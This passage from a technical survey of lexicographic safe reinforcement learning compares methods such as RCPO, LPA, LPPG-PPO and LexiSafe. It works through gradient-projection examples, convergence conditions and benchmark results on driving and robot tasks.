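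The mismatch is worst in Intersection. RCPO's bound allows an average of one collision per trip, which is too loose to be a useful safety constraint for a car. Without discounting, the value-at-risk limit allows a collision on at most one trip in 20. If a random driver averaged no more than one collision per trip, RCPO met its target, while the value-at-risk method fell far short of its own.

Tuning may also have affected the results. Miryoosefi and colleagues searched over learning rates for both ApproPO and RCPO in their test, and the two methods performed about equally well. Skalse and colleagues report one learning rate per environment for the neural networks, which may have suited some methods better than others. They also used a different algorithm inside ApproPO, so its poor result in GridNav may be partly due to the change of algorithm.

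The tasks were also small. The CartSafe networks had two hidden layers of 24 neurons each. Every environment had only one cost and one reward, so these tests couldn't show what a full priority order adds to a single well-chosen bound.

### When the agent fails to learn the first objective

Skalse and colleagues describe the Intersection result as graceful failure. When the higher-priority objective is too difficult, their algorithms still optimise the lower-priority one.

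This happens because LA2C and LPPO preserve only the performance that training has reached. Suppose a good driver would average 0.05 collisions per trip, but training levels off at 0.8, no better than acting at random. With a tolerance of 0.02, LA2C then allows up to 0.82 collisions per trip while optimizing for reaching the destination.

This behaviour is defensible. If no policy can get below 0.8 collisions per trip, all policies at that level tie on safety, so the priority order ranks them by reward. Even if a safer policy exists, a car that collides 0.8 times per trip and reaches its destination is more useful than one that collides just as often and never arrives. The multiplier also stops the agent from giving up much more safety for reward.

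The agent can't tell whether its first objective can't be improved or it just hasn't learned how to improve it, and the Intersection test doesn't show which was the case. If standing still would have prevented most collisions, a car that never moved would have ranked higher under a strict order. In that case, the car that reached its destination gave up some safety to get there, which the user tried to forbid by putting safety first.

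The extra competence could also make the failure more dangerous. People are more likely to use a car that usually reaches its destination than one that never does, even if it averages 0.8 collisions per trip. They might not notice the problem in its training record either, because the reward rises and the multiplier stays low while the agent keeps to the level it recorded.

A fixed bound makes this kind of failure easier to see. If the bound were 0.1 collisions per trip, RCPO's multiplier would keep rising as long as the car exceeded it, and ApproPO could report finding no acceptable policy. RCPO also earned a high reward in Intersection with as many collisions as a random agent, so a bound only helps if it is strict enough.

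Constrained and lexicographic methods can be combined. A user could set a maximum acceptable cost and stop training if the cost, as the first objective, levels off above it. Below that maximum, the lexicographic method would still minimize the cost before pursuing reward. The user would need to know what cost is acceptable, which depends on how much harm a collision does, but would not need to know what cost is attainable. Without this check, the method goes on to pursue reward even when it has failed to learn safe behavior, which is useful in a simulator but dangerous in a real car.

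### Comparisons since 2022

*LexiSafe* (2026) applies a related method, with safety as the first objective, to offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset.

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* offers some independent evidence that lexicographic training can make an agent too cautious. It compares dynamic programming with reinforcement learning on a simple vehicle model. The reinforcement learning agent trains in lexicographic stages, the last of which adjusts a multiplier until the policy reaches a chosen probability of safety. The final target is therefore a fixed bound, and the priority order only determines how training reaches it.

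The resulting agent took conservative routes, which the paper suggests may be because training approaches the final balance between cost and safety from the safest policy. LA2C and LPPO also start by securing safety, so a similar effect could explain their low rewards in CartSafe. Starting the last stage from a less cautious policy could test this. The multiplier's step size was also about three times the actor's, but the theory behind RCPO requires the multiplier to change more slowly than the actor.

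Fixed-bound methods have meanwhile become harder to beat. *CRAX* (2026), a set of eight simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning, trains its baselines for 500 million steps on the easiest level and repeats each test with ten random seeds. PPO with a learned multiplier had the best safety record and was the only baseline to meet every cost bound on the two harder levels.

That algorithm is a natural baseline for LPPO because both combine PPO with multipliers. A fair test would first train an agent to minimise cost alone, then set the constrained algorithm's bound to the cost that agent reached plus a chosen slack. LPPO would have to find the attainable cost during training, so the test would measure how much reward and training time a user loses by not knowing it in advance.

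## Projected gradients and offline training, 2024 to 2026

A learned multiplier rises only after a higher-priority objective has dropped below its permitted level. Two later approaches are meant to avoid that drop. Gradient projection removes the part of each policy update that would lower a higher-priority objective. Offline training uses only recorded data, so the agent takes no risks in the real environment while it learns.

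### Removing the conflict from a gradient

Suppose a delivery robot's policy has two parameters. Its safety gradient is $g_1=(1,0)$ and its parcel gradient is $g_2=(-1,1)$. Following $g_2$ would lower safety, because $g_1^\top g_2=-1$. When this product is negative, projection adds just enough of $g_1$ to make it zero:

$$d=g_2-\frac{g_1^\top g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1=(-1,1)+(1,0)=(0,1)$$

The parcel objective now improves at a rate of 1 instead of 2, and safety stays the same to first order. If the product is zero or positive, the robot follows $g_2$ unchanged.

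However, a real step has a finite length, and safety may curve downwards along it. If safety is $-(x^2+y^2)/2$ and the robot is at (−1, 0), a step of 0.1 along (0, 1) lowers safety from −0.5 to −0.505. Tercan and Prabhu's lexicographic projection algorithm (LPA) therefore restricts the update to a cone around the safety gradient $g_1$. The user sets a margin ψ, and the update may point at most 90° − ψ away from $g_1$.

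With a margin of 10°, the closest vector to (−1, 1) in the cone is about (0.14, 0.80). A step of 0.1 now raises safety to about −0.489, while the rate of improvement in parcels falls from 1 to 0.66. If the margin is above 22.5°, no direction is close enough to both gradients, so LPA finds no acceptable update.

### How LPA chooses a direction

Every objective except the last has a threshold. LPA finds a direction in four steps:

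1. Pick the highest-ranked objective that is below its threshold, or the last objective if there is none.
2. Start with that objective's gradient.
3. Go through the higher objectives in order. Whenever the direction lies outside an objective's cone, replace it with the nearest vector inside.
4. Check the result against all these cones, including that of the objective being improved. If it fails, return no direction.

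The last check is necessary because projecting onto one cone can push the direction out of an earlier one. Uchibe and Doya's 2008 projection method ignored the most violated constraints when it found no valid direction. LPA stops instead, because one of those constraints might be the most important.

Strictly protecting a higher-priority objective can block improvement in a lower-priority one even when the first is above its threshold. In the speed problem, safety is $10-x^2$ and the robot delivers $10x$ parcels, where *x* is its excess speed. At *x* = 0.1, safety is 9.99. A threshold of 9.75 would allow *x* = 0.5 and five times as many parcels, but the safety and delivery gradients point in opposite directions, so projection blocks any increase in speed.

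An optional setting called active constraints fixes this by protecting an objective only when its score is no more than a buffer *b* above the threshold. With *b* = 0, the robot can speed up until *x* = 0.5 and safety reaches 9.75.

Tercan and Prabhu tested this setting on a two-variable problem with a threshold of −0.5 on the first function. Without the setting, the first function ended at −0.450 and the second at −0.580. With the setting and a small buffer, they ended at −0.496 and −0.554, though the path zigzagged because LPA repeatedly reduced the first function too much and then corrected the error. The exact optimum for the second function is about −0.44, so both runs fell well short.

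### Lexicographic REINFORCE and noisy gradients

REINFORCE is one of the simplest policy-gradient methods. After each run, it adjusts the probability of each action according to the return that followed. Tercan and Prabhu's lexicographic version calculates one gradient per objective from the same run, and LPA combines them into a single update.

It also uses that one run to decide which objectives have reached their thresholds. If a robot reaches its goal on half of its runs, the goal objective looks satisfied after every success, and the update then targets a lower objective. Training can therefore shift to lower objectives while the policy's average performance on the top one is still poor.

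Tercan and Prabhu note that the method might be sensitive to noise in the gradients. An example shows why. Suppose the true safety gradient is (1, 0), but the estimate is (1, 0.5) half of the time and (1, −0.5) otherwise. The estimate is right on average, but the projected updates are not:

| Estimated safety gradient | Projected update | True effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (−0.6, 1.2) | −0.6 |
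| (1, −0.5) | (0.2, 0.4) | +0.2 |
| Average | (−0.2, 0.8) | −0.2 |

Safety therefore falls steadily, even though every update looks harmless. Ruling out the harmful update requires a margin of about 27°, but with that margin LPA finds no direction for the other estimate. Tercan and Prabhu expect actor-critic methods to help because these methods produce less noisy gradient estimates.

They tested lexicographic REINFORCE on two mazes designed around the weaknesses of thresholded Q-learning. In the first maze, the top objective was to avoid bad tiles and the second was to finish quickly. Seven of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of test episodes. In the second maze, the top objective was to reach the goal and the second was to avoid bad tiles. Only four of ten runs reached 90%, after 4,000 episodes each. This is progress, since thresholded Q-learning cannot solve either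 kind of task reliably, but lexicographic REINFORCE is not yet dependable even on a small maze.

The third test was Fruit Tree Navigation, in which an agent chooses left or right five times to reach one of 32 fruits, each with six nutrient scores. Thresholded Q-learning and projection without a margin both failed to find the desired fruit. Lexicographic REINFORCE succeeded with the right margin but was sensitive to the choice of margin. The results are averages over only three training runs.

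### What the projection theorem covers

Tercan and Prabhu prove that, with a small enough step, LPA never lowers an objective that has reached its threshold. The objective LPA is currently improving rises until it reaches its optimum or no acceptable direction remains. The proof assumes exact gradients and objectives that are concave and smooth in the parameters. Returns are generally not concave in a neural network's parameters, so the theorem doesn't cover the maze experiments.

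For two objectives, the step size α must satisfy

$$\alpha\le\frac{2\sin\psi\,\|g_1\|}{L\,\sin(\psi+\varphi)\,\|g_2\|}$$

where φ is the angle between the gradients and *L* limits how quickly they can change. In the two-parameter example with a 10° margin, *L* is 1 for safety and the limit is about 0.43.

The limit is zero when there is no margin, and it shrinks to zero near the top objective's maximum, where $g_1$ vanishes. The guarantee is therefore better suited to a threshold comfortably below the maximum than to a strict order. A point with no acceptable direction need not be a lexicographic optimum, since reaching a better policy may require a temporary loss.

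### Projection without thresholds

Qiu and colleagues removed the thresholds and the margin. Their algorithm is designed to keep each higher-priority objective from falling below its current level, and it works with PPO and other policy-gradient methods.

It also replaces LPA's single pass through the higher objectives with an exact projection. Suppose there are three parameters, and the objectives' gradients are (1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1) in order of priority. A single pass compares the third gradient with the first and leaves it unchanged, then compares it with the second and changes it to (−0.5, −0.5, 1). That direction lowers the first objective, so LPA without a margin would stop. The exact projection gives (0, 0, 1), which improves the third objective and leaves the other two unchanged.

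Dykstra's projection algorithm finds this direction. It cycles through the objectives, storing the correction it makes for each one and undoing that correction before projecting for the same objective again. In this example, the error halves on every cycle. With three objectives, Dykstra's algorithm took about 0.9 milliseconds per update, compared with 18 to 27 milliseconds for general-purpose solvers. By about 100 objectives, it was no longer faster.

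Qiu and colleagues also vary which objective each update improves. They pick one uniformly at random and protect only the objectives ranked above it. If the projected gradient is zero, they move up to the next objective. The top objective therefore gets regular updates of its own, which can reverse earlier losses on it.

They compared the PPO version, LPPG-PPO, with LPA and LPPO. The agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order. These are average returns over ten training runs of a million steps:

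| Method | One goal: map, obstacle, goal | Two goals: map, obstacle, first goal, second goal |
|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100, −19, 714 | 98, 0, 631, 246 |
| LPPO | 100, −20, 740 | 100, −10, 753, 382 |
| LPPG-PPO, no random choice | 100, −12, 704 | 98, 0, 199, 604 |
| LPPG-PPO | 98, 0, 427 | 96, 0, 587, 459 |

LPPG-PPO was the only method that completed every task. Without the random choice, it favoured the second goal over the first.

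Yet ranking the methods by these averages in strict lexicographic order would put LPPG-PPO last in both columns, because it had the lowest score for staying on the map. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing points to leftover exploration noise. Their method comes out ahead because they judge each task as completed or not, which works like a threshold. They also set up the rival methods themselves, and attribute LPA's failures to the difficulty of choosing its thresholds and LPPO's to its multiplier settings. The comparison is therefore good evidence that those methods need careful tuning, but weaker evidence of how they perform when well tuned.

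A similar problem appears with a simulated humanoid that should stay upright first, move forward second and save effort third. Over five training runs, LPPG-PPO scored 543 for staying upright, compared with 571 for PPO with its default weights. The difference is small relative to the variation between runs, but a method that puts staying upright first should not score lower on it. Qiu and colleagues explain that only some of the updates target that objective. LPPG-PPO did better on the other two objectives, scoring 108 for moving forward compared with PPO's 62, and reducing the effort penalty from 27 to 16.

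Their convergence theorem has a gap exactly where priorities matter. It limits the step size to

$$\alpha\le\min_i\frac{2\,g_i^\top d}{L_i\|d\|^2}$$

When projection has removed a conflict, $g_i^\top d$ is zero for the protected objective, so the theorem's step-size limit is also zero. This happens for the update (0, 1) in the two-parameter example. LPA's margin addresses the same problem.

### Learning from recorded data

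*LexiSafe* trains its agent offline. The main danger in offline learning is that the agent overestimates the value of actions missing from the data, because it can't test them. LexiSafe therefore builds on implicit Q-learning, which trains its critics only on recorded actions.

Cost and reward each have two critics, which estimate action values *Q* and state values *V*. The state-value critics use an asymmetric error that skews their estimates towards the higher action values. If a state has two equally common recorded actions worth 0 and 10, the usual setting of 0.7 gives a state value of 7 instead of the average, 5. This makes the reward estimate optimistic and the cost estimate cautious.

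The policy then learns by weighted imitation. It raises the probability of each recorded action in proportion to a weight:

$$\text{safety stage: }e^{-\beta_cA_c(s,a)},\qquad \text{reward stage: }e^{\beta_rA_r(s,a)-\lambda A_c(s,a)}$$

Here $A_c$ and $A_r$ are the action's advantages for cost and reward, $\beta_c$ and $\beta_r$ control how strongly the weights favour better actions, and λ is a learned multiplier. With both β values at 1, a car that can brake or accelerate might have these weights:

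| Recorded action | $A_c$ | $A_r$ | Safety stage | Reward stage, λ = 0 | Reward stage, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.5 | −1 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 1.65 |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 | 2.72 | 0.61 |

The safety and reward stages train the same network. The safety stage favours braking, and the reward stage would reverse that preference unless the multiplier λ is large enough (above 2 in this example). The pseudocode alternates between the stages on every update, but the paper also allows the safety stage to finish first.

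LexiSafe adjusts λ by the standard rule, which compares estimated cost with a fixed limit. But the estimate seems to depend only on the recorded data and the critics trained on it, not on how the current policy behaves. If the limit is 10 and the estimate settles at 15, λ keeps rising even if the policy's true cost has fallen to 5. If it settles at 8, λ falls to zero even if the true cost is 20. LA2C avoids this problem because it can run its policy and measure its cost.

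### Several levels of safety

When there are several ranked costs, such as crashes first and speeding second, LexiSafe gives each one its own critics, limit and multiplier. It has one safety stage per cost, followed by a reward stage that penalises every cost.

The losses don't fully enforce the ranking. The stage that reduces speeding uses only the speeding advantage and has no term to protect the progress on crashes. When the stages alternate on every update, the method treats crashes and speeding similarly, whatever their order.

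*LexiSafe* tests this version in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, first with crashes ranked above speeding and then with speeding ranked above crashes. In both cases, the policy met the limit for the higher-ranked cost, then the limit for the other, and then increased its reward. A weighted sum failed to produce a satisfactory policy at crash weights from 10 to 5,000, but the test kept the speeding weight at 1.

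The final policy met both limits under either order. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the order of constraints does not affect the optimal policy when the agent can satisfy them all. The test therefore shows the order in which LexiSafe learns, but not which limit it would break if it could not meet both.

### What the data must contain

The theory behind LexiSafe assumes that the dataset covers everything the learned policy might do. Specifically, there must be a finite constant *C* such that the policy takes any action in any state at most *C* times as often as the recorded behaviour did. If braking at a certain junction makes up 20% of the learned policy's steps but only 1% of the steps in the data, *C* is at least 20. If the data never include it, no finite *C* exists and the theorem does not apply.

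Under this assumption, *LexiSafe* bounds how far the policy from the safety stage can exceed the cost limit and how much reward the final policy can lose. Neither bound covers the final policy's cost. After the reward stage, safety depends on the multiplier, about which the paper proves nothing.

The number of samples needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

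and also with the size of the network. Halving the error takes four times as much data. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995, the value in the experiments, takes 16 times as much. At γ = 0.995, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ alone is 1.6 billion, so the formula shows which factors matter but is no practical guide to how much data to collect. The paper acknowledges that its bounds may be loose for deep networks. It credits Xue and colleagues (2025) with the first result of this kind for lexicographic learning, which covers linear MDPs.

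### Scores against other offline methods

*LexiSafe* compares the single-cost version with five other offline methods on 12 simulated robot tasks. A cost below 1 means that the policy stayed within its limit. These averages, calculated from the published scores, cover all 12 tasks:

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 9 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
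| COptiDICE | 4 | 0.52 | 2.45 |
| CPQ | 7 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| FISOR | 12 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| LSPC-O | 12 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| LexiSafe | 12 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

LexiSafe is a strong constrained method. It had the highest average reward and met every limit, though its lead over LSPC-O, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, was small.

FISOR's average cost was about a ninth of LexiSafe's, so FISOR would rank well ahead if lower cost always came first. LexiSafe's cost is higher because its reward stage allows any policy within the cost limit. Despite its name, LexiSafe solves a fixed-threshold problem, much like the constrained methods it competes with.

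### Projection compared with learned multipliers

Projection also produces a weighted sum of the gradients, but it recalculates the weight at every update. In the two-parameter example, the weight on safety is 1. In the speed problem it is 5/*x*, the multiplier that would make an excess speed of *x* optimal. Projection therefore needs no step size for a multiplier, and there is no delay while a multiplier grows.

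The drawback is that the weight does not depend on past losses. If noise has lowered safety by 0.3, projection preserves the lower level, whereas a learned multiplier keeps rising until safety recovers. LPA compensates by optimizing safety again when the safety score falls below the threshold, and LPPG-PPO by reserving some updates for safety.

Neither projection method makes early training safe, because a new policy has no good level of safety to preserve and the agent has to take unsafe actions to learn which ones are unsafe. Offline training avoids that risk, but the policy isn't really tested until someone deploys it.

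The methods also need different tuning. LA2C and LPPO need a tolerance and a sequence of step sizes. LPA replaces these with thresholds, a margin and an optional buffer. LPPG-PPO needs the fewest settings. LexiSafe still has a multiplier to tune, along with its cost limits and β values.

None of these newer methods measures slack from the best attainable value. Qiu and colleagues allow a small decline ε in a higher-priority objective, but this limit applies to each update separately. With a step size of 0.00005 and ε = 1, an objective can lose 0.00005 per update, or 5 over 100,000 updates. A user who wants a total slack of δ with LPA could first train for safety alone, then set the threshold δ below the score reached. With LexiSafe, the user would have to estimate the lowest attainable cost from the recorded data, without being able to run a policy to check it.
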